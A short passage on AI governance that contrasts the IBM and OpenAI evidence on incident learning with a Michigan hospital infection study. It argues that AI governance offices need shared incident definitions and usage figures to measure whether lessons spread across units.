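The AI evidence here doesn't show whether a lesson from one unit prevented the same problem in another. IBM's survey counts changes to policy, and OpenAI's account describes new safeguards and a search for past harm. The Michigan researchers could measure their effect because every hospital unit already counted infections and days of tube use the same way. An AI governance office won't have comparable figures until its units agree on what counts as an incident and record how much they use each system.
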